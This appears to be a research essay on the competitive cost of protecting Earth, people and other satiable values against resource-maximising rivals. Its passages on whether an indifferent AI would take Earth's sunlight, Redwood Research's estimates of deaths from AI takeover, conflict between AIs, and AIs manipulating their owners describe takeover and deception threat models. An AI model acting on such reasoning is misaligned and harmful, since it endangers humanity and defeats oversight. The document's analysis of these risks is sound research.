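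Real markets also select savers less reliably than these models suggest. People cannot insure against or bet on every possible event, and *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes how this can ruin sensible investors. If optimists bid up the price of an asset, a realistic investor may correctly decide that saving is not worthwhile and spend more now. The optimists then save more than she does, and her share of wealth shrinks towards zero. Selection can also be too slow to matter much in practice, as *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) finds for investors with mistaken beliefs. In the growth model, someone who spends 0.1 per cent of her wealth a year takes almost 700 years to fall to half her rival's wealth.

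### Where the growth model fails

The model assumes both parties earn the same return. Trammell thinks richer investors will probably earn more, partly because they can buy into private companies that are closed to everyone else. Private companies held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. If returns rise with wealth, the loss from a fixed cost may no longer be bounded, because a party that fell 10 per cent behind at the start would grow more slowly from then on.

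It also assumes that people keep what they own. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody seizes all of an owner's investments, she has only a 37 per cent chance of still holding them after a century. This need not increase her expansion tax, because her rival may face the same danger, but it makes waiting much less attractive. If a seizure happens, the mother will already have had her years of care, while an owner who put off all her spending would have got nothing from her investments. Either party may also have to pay for guards, and the cost may change over time.

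Governments could instead use their power over property to narrow the gap. Trammell discusses a progressive tax on capital, which would fall most heavily on whoever had saved most, and a rule that everyone must spend a minimum share of their wealth. If the pure expander also had to spend 1 per cent a year, an owner who spent 1 per cent on her neighbours would not fall behind it. Such rules would need international agreement, because capital can move to countries with lower taxes, and eventually perhaps to international waters or space.

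Growth cannot last for ever. If returns of 10 per cent stop after a century, the daughter who started with 100 has about 2 million, and her mother's care costs 1 a year. She could pay that for a million years before losing half of her money. If growth had stopped on the first day, she would have run out in a century. So the fixed cost is small relative to her wealth only if a long period of growth comes first. Natural resources now earn about 5 per cent of world income. Trammell presumes that this share will eventually approach 100 per cent as solar panels and robot factories fill the world, though he thinks that may be a long way off.

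The most serious problem for present-bound values is that money cannot always buy more of what they need. Trammell told Patel that one robot might turn into a hundred within a year while the number of ballerinas stayed the same. The price of a ballet performance would then rise sharply when measured in robots. The price of the mother's care would also rise if she insisted on a human nurse. She would need the same number of hours each week, but if their price in capital rose at a rate of 0.60 while returns were 0.70, the daughter's lasting loss would be 10 per cent instead of 1.4 per cent. If the price rose as fast as the returns, the loss would have no limit. If the mother were happy with a robot nurse, she would avoid this problem, and her care might get cheaper every year.

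Many people would probably insist on a human for some things. In the same interview, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, described an experiment in which people bid real money for a single art print. They valued it much more if a person had made it than if an AI had.

The owner who loves the forest also gives up whatever the quarry would have paid for the land. That may be very little today, when the price of a typical American house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. But if industry runs short of land on Earth, the rent she turns down could rise as fast as her rival's wealth, even though the forest needs no more care than before.

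## Protecting Earth while industry still depends on it

The owner's forest stands on the only planet with factories, power stations and launch sites, and everyone who hopes to settle space has to start there. If the forest stood on a planet far from the Sun, nobody would want the land for a very long time. Earth is still a tiny part of what settlers could eventually use. The Sun has about 330,000 times Earth's mass and, as *On Eating the Sun* points out, contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years. Settlers give up little by leaving Earth alone once industry has spread through the solar system, but they may give up a great deal by doing so before then.

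### Earth's share of the sunlight

The Sun shines equally in every direction. By the time its light has travelled a distance d, it covers a sphere of area 4πd². Earth, with radius R, catches what falls on a disc of area πR², so its share is

πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R ÷ 2d)²

Earth has a radius of about 6.4 million metres and is about 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output. The Sun puts out 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, nearly 10,000 times as much power as people use today.

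A much larger economy might build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate collectors that orbit the Sun and catch most of its light. Earth would freeze unless the collectors' owners left a gap for sunlight to reach it, but the gap would barely reduce the energy they collect. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates that six hours of a full swarm's output could launch fusion-powered probes at every galaxy such probes can reach. With a gap for Earth, collecting that energy would take about ten millionths of a second longer.

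They would not need Earth's rock either. If each probe delivers a 30-gram machine that can copy itself, the heaviest fleet that Armstrong and Sandberg consider weighs about 23 billion tonnes, as much as an asteroid 2.6 kilometres across. With 500-tonne machines, which Armstrong and Sandberg treat as an upper limit, the fleet would use about a thousandth of Mercury's mass.

### Whether an indifferent AI would leave a gap

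Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) argues in *The Sun is big* that a superintelligent AI would not necessarily leave Earth alone just because the solar system is so big, as some people conclude. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. The same share of the roughly $170 billion that Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, had is $77. He would not miss $77, but he won't send it to a stranger unless he wants to. Similarly, an AI that doesn't care about anything on Earth would gain slightly by capturing Earth's share of the sunlight, and by its own standards it would lose nothing.

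People might not be able to buy the sunlight instead. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but Yudkowsky argues that this result assumes both countries continue to exist. An AI strong enough to take the sunlight can compare what people would offer for it with what the AI could make by using it, and it would be surprising if people made better use of it. Similarly, horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than the hay they ate.

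Yudkowsky's readers noticed that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity. As a share of his wealth, that is more than a million times the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. Arnault had some interest in the causes he gave to, so this doesn't refute Yudkowsky, but it shows how little interest would be enough. In a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano argues that humanity would spend more than a trillionth of its resources, or about $100 a year in total, on many things it barely cares about, including respect for gods that most people think don't exist. If an AI's preferences are even roughly as messy as humanity's, a little concern for the people who built it might be enough to save them.

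Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning it. He also expects that an AI which cared slightly about something like humans might build an improved version and discard the originals. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that preserving Earth takes more resources than keeping people alive in shelters, which in turn takes more than running their minds on computers. An AI with very slight concern for humans might choose one of the less demanding options and boil the oceans, in which case the owner of the forest would still lose it.

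An AI might also spare people because somebody else, such as an alien civilisation it expects to meet, would reward it for doing so. Another of Yudkowsky's readers argued that people would fight back and that other AIs would distrust one that killed for raw materials it could find elsewhere. The reply was that a sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone too quickly for resistance to matter.

Redwood Research estimates perhaps an 85 per cent chance that an AI which had seized power would have at least a slight motive, from whatever source, to keep people alive. A reader who accepted the basic argument could not put that chance above 10 to 15 per cent. Nobody has observed an AI in this position, so these numbers are mostly guesses about how minds form preferences. Yudkowsky is right that the size of the Sun does not by itself settle whether the AI would spare Earth, but if the AI has any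 concern for Earth at all, it matters a great deal that it would give up little by sparing it.

### When the AI obeys its owner

If an AI is obedient, Earth's protection depends on whether the AI's owner cares about Earth. The owner who loves her forest can tell her AI to leave a gap for Earth's sunlight, but the owner who wants as many happy lives as possible might tell hers to close it. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Earth's sunlight carries enough power for about 200,000 times as many bodies as there are people now. If the second owner counts every life equally, she should move the present population elsewhere and use the light. Her AI would then take the forest's sunlight, as Yudkowsky expects an indifferent AI to do.

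Anyone else's collectors could shade the forest, so its owner needs the other owners to agree to protect its sunlight, or enough power to stop them from blocking it. But the sunlight is only a small part of what she is asking for, because protecting Earth also takes time.

If keeping Earth habitable delays the settlement of space by a year, the distance anyone can eventually reach shrinks by about one light year out of 15 billion, and the volume within reach by about one part in 5 billion. This loss is tiny, but vastly larger than the loss from leaving a small gap around one star out of 10^22. Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and Redwood Research thinks it would probably be less than a month.

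A month's delay hardly matters to a whole society, but it might matter a lot between rivals. Christiano thinks that going even a couple of days faster could win one of them a much larger share. He considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, because the AIs might need to grow fast or seize resources to win. Obedient AIs could face the same pressure if their owners were in a similar race.

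### While nearly all industry is on Earth

How much is lost to a delay depends on how fast industry is growing. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast it would grow if AI could do all the work people do, including physical work through robots. Today it makes little sense to build far more factories, because there would be nobody to staff them. Once factories can also produce robot workers, most of their output can go into building more factories.

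Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could copy itself. Using only the production methods of 2017, output could double about once a year. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but it would stay well under two years. If the economy also gave up fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

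A rival that doubles every year is eight times its original size after three years. The table compares it with a party that started at the same size but held back for Earth's sake. The last column is based on the assumption that the two parties' shares after three years are final.

| What the party does for three years | Its growth | The rival's lead | Expansion tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds nothing new | None | 8 times | 78% |
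| Gives up fossil fuels and doubles every two years | 2.8 times | 2.8 times | 48% |
| Reinvests only half its output and doubles every 20 months | 3.5 times | 2.3 times | 39% |

These losses are large for such a short period, and shorter doubling times would make them larger. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss a case for doubling times as short as a week. At that rate, a three-week delay would do as much damage as a three-year delay does in the table.

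Growth may also start more slowly. Binder calculates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, because the robots and automated factories don't exist yet. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that output of four-legged robots is doubling every 10 months, but output of robotic arms, a much more established product, only every 8 years. In the most comparable historical cases, such as mobilisation for the Second World War, sudden demand sped up growth in production by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2, which would be far too little to make output of robotic arms double every year. Binder's figure is better read as what a fully automated economy could do than as a forecast for its first few years.

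Growth at this speed would soon run into the planet's limits. According to 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, waste heat is the limit that is hardest to engineer around. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and, as the blog Do the Math explains, Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. Ores are probably a smaller problem, since mining is only about 1 per cent of output and even much higher costs would slow growth only slightly.

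People now use about 2 × 10^13 watts. Ten doublings would bring this to about 2 × 10^16 watts, roughly a sixth of the power that Earth absorbs from the Sun. The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so Earth's absolute temperature would have to rise by about 4 per cent, or more than 10 degrees Celsius, for it to shed heat as fast as it gained it. After only six doublings, the warming would be about 0.7 degrees. Ten doublings would take 300 years at the 2.3 per cent yearly growth that Do the Math uses as its example, and ten years at Binder's rate.

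Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because they use light that already reaches Earth. But at 25% efficiency, they would have to cover roughly three times Earth's land area to supply 2 × 10^16 watts. Long before power demand reached that level, someone would want to build panels where the forest is.

The forest's owner might therefore want industry on Earth to stop growing after six doublings, while a rival who doesn't care about the climate continues to ten. The rival would then have 16 times as much industry to start building in space.

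### How long a head start lasts

The need for Earth's industry ends once machines elsewhere can copy themselves. Armstrong and Sandberg describe how this might happen on Mercury. Machines there start with one square kilometre of solar panels, dig up rock, and turn it into collectors, which they launch into orbit around the Sun. The collectors beam power back, so the machines can dig faster. If it takes five years to turn rock into working collectors, the machines take the whole planet apart in about 31 years, removing most of the mass in the last four.

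The equipment needed to start expanding in space is small compared with Earth's industry. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square kilometre of solar panels with an efficiency of one third would produce about 3 gigawatts, as much as three large nuclear reactors. An owner who loves the forest could therefore focus first on launching this equipment, then expand without using Earth any further.

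But a party that reaches Mercury three years after a rival would probably lose most of the planet before its own machines had grown large, because most of the digging happens at the end. The latecomer could turn to other planets or to asteroids, but the rival would by then have far more power with which to claim those too.

If both parties get a share of the Sun's output, a lead matters less for more distant places. With a ninth of the swarm's output, the slower party could launch a full fleet of probes in 54 hours, while its rival would need just under seven hours. A two-day gap hardly matters in a race that lasts billions of years. The three-year delay matters more. If luck varies the gap between two probes' arrivals by about ten years, as assumed earlier, a party that launches three years late wins 38 per cent of the galaxies instead of half, an expansion tax of about 24 per cent. The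 tax for a month's delay is about 0.7 per cent.

A faster probe can make up for a late start. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light years, a probe that is faster by one part in a billion can leave a year later and arrive at the same time. But a richer rival can usually match the extra speed. In the simplest version of Sandberg's race, the group with more resources gets everything because it sends the same probes to the same places slightly faster. The poorer group does better once both sides have reached the practical speed limit.

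### Rules that bind everyone

Holding back alone is a competitive disadvantage and, worse, may not protect Earth. If the forest's owner stops after six doublings and her rival doesn't, she falls behind and the forest overheats anyway. She could look after her mother whatever her rivals did, but to protect the climate she has to limit what everyone does.

A rule that binds everyone also keeps any party from falling behind the others. Suppose all parties agree to double every two years instead of every year, for ten years. Each grows by a factor of 32 instead of 1,024, so each is much poorer than it could have been. But their shares are the same as they would have been without the rule, so the expansion tax is zero. If they then return to full speed, they are all five years behind schedule and lose about a billionth of the volume they could have reached.

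Real rules rarely affect everyone equally. A ban on fossil fuels is harder on a country with plenty of coal than on one with plenty of sunny desert. A limit on total waste heat must be divided into quotas, and whoever gets the largest quota grows fastest. A rule that sends heavy industry into space favours whoever has the best rockets. These differences bring back some of the expansion tax, though the parties could compensate one another.

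Reasonable rules might not slow growth very much. Binder's estimate of a yearly doubling is based on the methods of American factories in 2017, which already had to obey environmental and safety laws. According to Forethought's summary of an interview with him, the result also holds under heavy regulation.

Enforcement looks harder. Binder expects that if one American state kept the robots out, a neighbouring state would get the factories and the profits. Binder also says a pact between the United States and China would not be enough, because any third country could still buy or build the robots and AI. A government that can ignore the people living near a proposed power station can build it sooner. Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in an industrial race, and whether such a government could lose the race to build advanced AI but still dominate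 industry.

A pure expander has good reason to resist a common rule. It would lose almost nothing if everyone delayed, but without the rule it might grow from an equal share to eight ninths of everything. It will agree only if the others can force it to or offer it something in return, such as a larger share of space.

Timing helps those who want a rule to protect Earth. Sandberg warns that parties must settle the ground rules for expansion before they are too far apart to enforce them. While nearly all industry is on one planet, everyone can see and reach the power stations. The limits on industry also need to last only until production has moved elsewhere.

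The rule about sunlight would have to last as long as the swarm. With the swarm in place, breaking the rule would gain the collectors' owners less than a billionth of the Sun's output. If other parties still cared about Earth and could punish anyone who blocked its sunlight, a very small penalty would deter an owner who cared only about resources.

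## The cost of defending what cannot be moved or replaced

Anyone who wants resources has a reason to avoid losing them, so a fine works on every kind of owner. A rival can also pressure the owner who loves her mother and the forest without touching her fortune, by threatening to harm either one, even if the rival has no use for them. Carlsmith's example of such a "unique vulnerability" is the need to protect frail biological humans.

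An owner whose AI protects her mother can fall behind her rivals in three ways. The AI may pay for guards, give in to a rival's demands, or turn down a profitable plan because it would endanger her mother. Only the guards would appear in her accounts as a cost of keeping her mother safe.

### The person whose wishes count

Christiano lists human fragility as one of the weak points of strategy-stealing, because an AI is meant both to take instructions from people and to protect them. An AI told to do what a particular human wants needs that human to stay alive, whereas a paperclip maximiser needs no one to survive because its goal doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

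Christiano treats persuasion as another kind of fragility. If a rival talks the owner into wanting something else, her AI will faithfully provide it. The rival can then use her whole fortune without outwitting her AI, and the richer the AI makes her, the more the rival gains by deceiving her.

Dai thinks attackers have an advantage here. An AI can easily learn to manipulate people, because it can check whether they have changed their minds. Learning to protect them is harder, because the AI has to distinguish manipulation from useful information and honest argument. One reply was that a hostile AI will have few opportunities to reach anybody if obedient AI systems run most of the world.

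A definition of manipulation might help the owner's AI decide what to let through. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, calls a statement manipulative if it leads people away from choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. To apply this definition, the AI would have to predict what the owner would choose under those conditions. This is fairly easy when somebody wants her bank password, but harder when somebody offers a new argument about whether a copy of her mother would be her mother.

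The AI could instead cut her off from all outside contact, but Dai points out that this would badly damage her moral development. It could also write down her wishes at the start and ignore any later change of mind, but then it could not correct mistakes. Fixing the wishes in this way would work fairly well for the owner who wants happy lives, provided her AI already knew what a happy life was, because a rival would then gain little by deceiving or killing her. For the owner who loves her neighbours, it would protect her instructions but leave the neighbours as easy to harm as before.

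### What guards cost

Security scholars call the relative investment each side needs in order to win the offence-defence balance, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains. The earlier toy contest for a galaxy split the prize in proportion to what each side burned. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a survey of contest models, calls this rule the Tullock function. It can also give a probability:

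chance that her mother stays safe = x ÷ (x + y)

Here x is what the daughter spends on defence and y is what the rival spends on attack. The daughter must spend nine times as much as the rival for a 90 per cent chance of safety, and 99 times as much for a 99 per cent chance.

The formula leaves out the mother's food and medicine. Suppose they require 0.1 units a year. If the rival spends 1 unit on an attack, a 99 per cent chance of safety requires 99 units, enough to feed and treat her for nearly a thousand years. If the rival can spend only a thousandth of a unit, the same chance of safety requires about as much as one year of her food and medicine.

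Technology can change these ratios greatly. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) gives a more general formula that raises both x and y to a power γ. A 99 per cent chance then takes about ten times the rival's spending if γ is 2, and almost ten thousand times if γ is one half.

The growth model from earlier shows what this does to her final share. Suppose the rival spends a fraction a of its wealth each year on the means to attack, and she must spend k units for each unit it spends. If she starts with W₀ and the rival with R, then after t years she has fallen behind an owner whom nobody threatens by

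loss = k × (R ÷ W₀) × (1 − e^(−at))

The table shows her loss after a century if she starts with 100 and the rival spends 1 per cent of its wealth a year.

| Rival's starting wealth | She spends a tenth as much as the rival | She spends as much as the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 6% |
| 100 | 6% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Everything, within 11 years |

Her mother's upkeep adds about 1 per cent to the loss at r = 0.10, whoever the rival is. Faster growth would reduce that 1 per cent but not the cost of defence, because the rival's spending would grow faster too. The cost of defending a satiable value can therefore ruin its owner even when the value needs very little upkeep.

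After a century of spending 1 per cent a year on attack, the rival has also fallen 63 per cent behind an owner who spent nothing. A pure expander would do this only if it expected to win more than it spent, or if it needed the weapons against somebody else anyway. Carlsmith's Locusts might do it without either reason, since he imagines that they love building weapons for their own sake.

Guards must also succeed everywhere, while an attacker needs only one success. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* calls this the "many-to-one" problem. If the mother's safety depends on 20 separate precautions, each 99 per cent reliable, the chance that all of them hold is 82 per cent.

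### When the attacker wants the prize

Rhinos in South Africa's Greater Kruger area find their own food, but protecting them is expensive. According to the University of Oxford's *Study finds dehorning rhinos drastically reduces poaching* (2025), reserves there spent $74 million on anti-poaching measures between 2017 and 2021. Most of it went on law enforcement, such as rangers, tracking dogs, helicopters and cameras, which led to more than 700 arrests. The study found no statistical evidence that this enforcement significantly reduced poaching, which killed 1,985 rhinos over seven years.

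Removing the horns worked much better. The University of Oxford's *Dehorning rhinos drastically reduces poaching* reports that dehorning cut poaching by 78 per cent and used 1.2 per cent of the rhino protection budget. Some poachers still killed dehorned rhinos for the stumps. But the horn was the main reason poachers attacked, and the reserves could remove it without killing the rhino.

The daughter can't always do the same. If a rival wants her mother's house, she can give up the house and move her mother somewhere else. But if the rival wants to frighten the daughter into handing over her fortune, her mother is a target because the daughter loves her.

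In the model of invasion in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021), defenders have an advantage that depends on a similar condition. An attacker who conquers a territory inherits any damage from the fighting. If that damage is at least as great as the attacker's cost of causing it, the defender is more than twice as likely to win, even when effort costs both sides the same. The forest's owner would have this advantage over a rival who wanted the timber, but not over the quarry company, which would have to clear the trees anyway.

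Redwood Research's estimates for an AI takeover also suggest that people can be in danger even when keeping them alive takes few resources. Redwood Research thinks that keeping people alive through the AI's industrial expansion would probably use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. An AI that cared slightly about people might spend that much, but such slight concern would do little to protect people whose deaths helped it win or keep power. Redwood Research roughly guesses that, if industrial expansion didn't wipe out humanity, the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of all people on average. That danger barely depends on how much food and housing people need.

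### Giving in

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a case in which Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. If he gives in, she uses the resources for things he doesn't value, and if he refuses, the animals may suffer. Either way, he would probably have preferred a world without Alice.

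Paying a rival reduces the owner's share more than spending the same sum on guards. Suppose the daughter and her rival each have 50 units. If she spends 10 on guards, she has 40 of the remaining 90, an expansion tax of 11 per cent. If she pays the 10 to her rival, she has 40 of 100, a tax of 20 per cent. Paying once may also invite further demands. Ten payments, each 5 per cent of her remaining wealth, would leave her with about 60 per cent of what she started with.

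How much a rival can demand from a daughter depends on how much she would give up for her mother. That may be everything, even if her mother lives on very little.

Committing never to give in can deter threats, but only if the rival learns of the commitment in time. A rival that knows of it and wants only money has no reason to make a threat, especially if carrying it out is expensive. But as the discussion of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* points out, a rival may commit itself to a threat because it expects the target to follow some other policy. The target's refusal to give in then comes too late to deter the rival, which may carry out the threat.

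Commitments can also cause conflicts. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that each create a successor bound to demand 60 per cent of some resource. If neither can check what the other has done until later, they may lock in demands that cannot both be met.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018) suggests giving an AI an extra goal that means nothing to its owner, so that rivals threaten that goal instead of something the owner values. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rival who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business. The owner tells his AI to care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money, which costs the same and is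 just as likely to work. If the AI refuses to give in, a rival who carries out the threat burns the money instead of attacking the business.

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to get language models to behave this way in 101 invented scenarios. Instructing a model to adopt the extra goal worked poorly. Two other methods worked much better, and about equally well. One was further training of GPT-3.5, an old model by 2026. The other split the task into separate steps. The model decided whether a scenario contained a threat against the extra goal, rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and answered the rewritten version without seeing the original. This second method had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

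These experiments show that a model can react to the two kinds of threat in much the same way, but they don't show that a rival would trust it to do so. A rival that doesn't believe the AI really cares about the burned money will go on threatening the business. Even a perfect surrogate goal wouldn't lower the daughter's expansion tax, because her AI would give in just as often as before. The goal would protect her mother when the AI refused.

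### Plans the AI has to turn down

An owner who refuses to risk a particular person's life can end up with a smaller share even if she spends nothing on guards and no one attacks her. Suppose a plan would raise her final share from 50 per cent to 60 per cent, but with a 2 per cent chance of killing her mother. If she won't accept that risk, her AI turns the plan down. A pure expander in her place would have accepted it and ended with 60 per cent. Her share is about 17 per cent smaller than the expander's, and that difference is her expansion tax.

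She may also have to turn down ways of defending herself. Fighting back against a rival could be the best way to keep her fortune, but her AI can't choose to fight if the war would probably reach her mother's town. A rival that knows this can demand more from her than from someone whose factories are all replaceable.

### What makes protection cheaper

Owners whose values depend only on machines still have to protect those machines. The owner who wants happy lives and a pure expander both have to keep their data centres, power stations and chip factories running. The expansion tax is only what the daughter spends beyond this basic protection. While all of them have their industry on Earth, the same defences may protect both the machines and the people living near them, so her extra spending could be small.

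Machines still have an advantage because their owners can spread them across many sites, while the mother can be at only one. If each site has a 10 per cent chance of surviving an attack, and the sites survive or fail independently, an AI with copies at 20 sites has an 88 per cent chance that at least one copy survives.

Unlike the forest, the mother can be moved, so the AI could take her to a shelter far from anything a rival wants. If doctors learned to suspend people safely, it could hide her in a small space, where she would need almost nothing until the competition ended. Redwood Research guesses that keeping people only as minds running on computers might take about a trillionth of long-run resources. That would suit the mother if she accepted that such a mind would still be her.

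Storing a person in a shelter creates a problem if she is also the one giving her AI orders. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. A war then kills everyone, leaving no one to approve a surrogate goal, even if adopting one would prevent further disaster. A principal who is asleep can't give approval either, so she would have to decide beforehand what her AI may do without her.

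Defence may also be easier than attack. One estimate mentioned earlier put the chance of this at 80 per cent, but that was for war in space, and her mother lives on Earth. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the balance there as hard to predict, because the same AI tools often help both sides. Software that finds security flaws, for example, can be used to repair them or to exploit them. The report also cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it, which is bad for anyone whose values depend on living bodies.

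A large difference in strength can outweigh all of this. In his reply to Soares, Christiano argued that even a moderately advanced civilisation of AIs could spend less than a trillionth of its resources and face less than a one-in-a-billion chance that humans would seriously inconvenience it. The same reasoning would favour people if they and their obedient AIs held 99 per cent of the world's resources. They could stop a hostile minority from arming itself instead of guarding every mother and forest, and each of them would contribute only a small share of the resources needed, but they would have to agree to act first. Forethought isn't sure that a legal system that could reliably prevent such threats would be stable and acceptable to everyone.

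### Threats against values that can wait

A rival can also threaten the owner who wants happy lives, either with destroying the resources she plans to use or with creating many miserable lives.

The threat to her resources adds little to her expansion tax, because a pure expander needs resources just as much and has to defend them too. But she may mind losing some of them more than the daughter would, because her value is scalable.

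The threat of misery is more serious, because a pure expander doesn't mind misery. Forethought points out that on many moral views, bad things count for more than good ones or take fewer resources to produce. Suppose one unit of resources can produce enough misery to cancel the happiness from 100 units. A rival with 1 per cent of all resources could cancel everything the other 99 per cent produced. To prevent this, the owner might give up a large part of her fortune, even though she could wait a billion years to create the lives she wants.

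Forethought adds that people with the correct moral views may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

For someone who wants galaxies full of happy lives, the danger from rivals is probably greatest later on, when they have enough resources to create misery on a vast scale. A rival with one data centre could create only a little misery, which would hardly count against so many happy lives. But a daughter who wants to protect her mother may be threatened sooner, because the same rival might already be able to kill her mother.

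## Dividing resources by place and time

The owner who loves her forest and the owner who wants happy lives compete today for the same money, land and power stations, but in the long run they want different things. The forest's owner needs one particular planet, starting now, while the other owner can use any galaxy, whenever she gets there. If each gives up what she barely wants, both can have nearly everything they care about, and the forest can survive even if its owner never outcompetes the other for resources.

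Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a bargain of this kind, in which people with ordinary ideas about a good life get the Milky Way and a smaller group of utilitarians gets every other galaxy within reach. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the same work, MacAskill describes a version in which environmentalists keep Earth and utilitarians take distant galaxies.

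Someone with a small share of all wealth can gain a lot from such trades. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait on it. He can get most of them, because most collectors would rather have his money. Groups might also trade because one is less patient or more averse to risk than the other. For example, a distant galaxy may turn out to belong to aliens already, and that risk matters more to someone who wants a guaranteed home than to someone who wants millions of galaxies.

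MacAskill thinks trade and compromise are the most likely way to reach a future close to the best possible. Even so, he guesses that if humanity survives, the future will on average be only 5 to 10 per cent as good as it could be. He and Moorhouse name several obstacles to trade. Groups that all want as many resources as possible have little to swap. Threats can turn bargaining into extortion, as they could for the daughter. If a few people hold all the power, many views will have nobody to bargain for them. A majority may also ban what a minority values most, which MacAskill compares to laws against psychedelic drugs. A hedonist might see those laws as a ban on some of the best experiences money can buy.

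### What each side gains

In *Stratified Utopia*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Nardo (2025) imagines space divided into shells around Earth. The innermost shells serve people who want ordinary human lives, and the outermost serve goals that always benefit from more resources and can wait billions of years for them.

Nardo illustrates the bargain with two sides, one near-focused and one far-focused. Let x be the share of near resources that goes to the far side, and y the share of distant resources that goes to it. Then

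near side's benefit = 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

far side's benefit = x + 100y

Each side cares 100 times as much about its favourite region as about the other one.

| Division | Near side's benefit | Far side's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Each side gets half of both regions | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Each side gets all of its favourite region | 100 | 100 |
| Each side gets all of the other region | 1 | 1 |

If the two sides would get an even split without a deal, specialising gives each another 49.5. Two standard bargaining rules lead to specialising. Nash's rule maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

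The near side can stop competing for most of the universe and still get 100 of the 101 units of benefit that owning everything would have given it, provided the far side keeps its promise. The measure used so far, the expansion tax, greatly overstates this loss. It is almost 100 per cent, because the near side ends up with no distant resources and the near region may be less than a billionth of the total.

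### Nardo's estimate of 5 per cent

Nardo thinks something like this division will happen if four premises hold.

| Premise | Probability | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each resource goes to whoever values it most | 75% | Everyone dies first, or the parties set out to harm one another |
| Near-focused and far-focused values have similar influence when the division happens | 50% | One side, a misaligned AI or an alien civilisation dominates |
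| The two sides still want different resources | 45% | Near-focused people come to want galaxies too |
| The division lasts | 30% | Nobody can enforce it, or attack is easier than defence |

Multiplying the four gives

0.75 × 0.50 × 0.45 × 0.30 ≈ 0.05

Nardo calls this a naive multiplication and could easily be persuaded to change the numbers. The multiplication is correct only if each probability assumes that the premises above it hold. If Nardo judged each premise separately, the true figure could be higher, because the premises tend to be true or false together. For example, people whose values stay the same are more likely both to want different resources and to stick to the original division.

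The 5 per cent is also not the chance that Earth survives, because if near-focused people dominate completely, the second premise is false and the forest is safe.

The premise with the highest probability looks too optimistic in one respect. Nardo expects even a war to produce the same division, since each side would fight hardest for the region it cares about. One reader objected that the winner of a real war would take everything, and that Nardo had started from an attractive future and worked backwards to arguments for it. Nardo accepted the criticism about working backwards. The objection about war also seems right when one side is much stronger, because the side that holds the galaxies can bring far more force to Earth than Earth can raise.

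Competition from aliens looks like a smaller problem. Nardo cites a model in which humanity meets expanding alien civilisations after 200 million to 2 billion years and ends up with 100,000 to 30 million galaxies. Even 100,000 galaxies should be plenty for anyone who wants an ordinary life on Earth, though Nardo worries that this might be too few to satisfy even near-focused people.

### When both sides want the same place

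Nardo hopes for a future in which nobody has anything to mourn, but concedes that contested holy sites make this impossible. Some people would mourn if the Jewish temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem were never rebuilt, and others would mourn if the al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it. Offering either group extra galaxies wouldn't resolve the conflict, because neither would accept them as a substitute for the site.

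MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people with similar values can have less to trade than people with very different ones. In their example, Annie and Bob both care most about worship, but of different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Claudia can probably strike a better deal with either of them than they can with each other.

Paying one side to give up its claim may make matters worse. Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) cites evidence that people become less willing to compromise on something sacred when offered money, but more willing when offered something else they hold sacred. Two religions with rival claims to two holy places might therefore settle by each giving up one, but a far-focused party couldn't settle such a dispute by offering stars in exchange.

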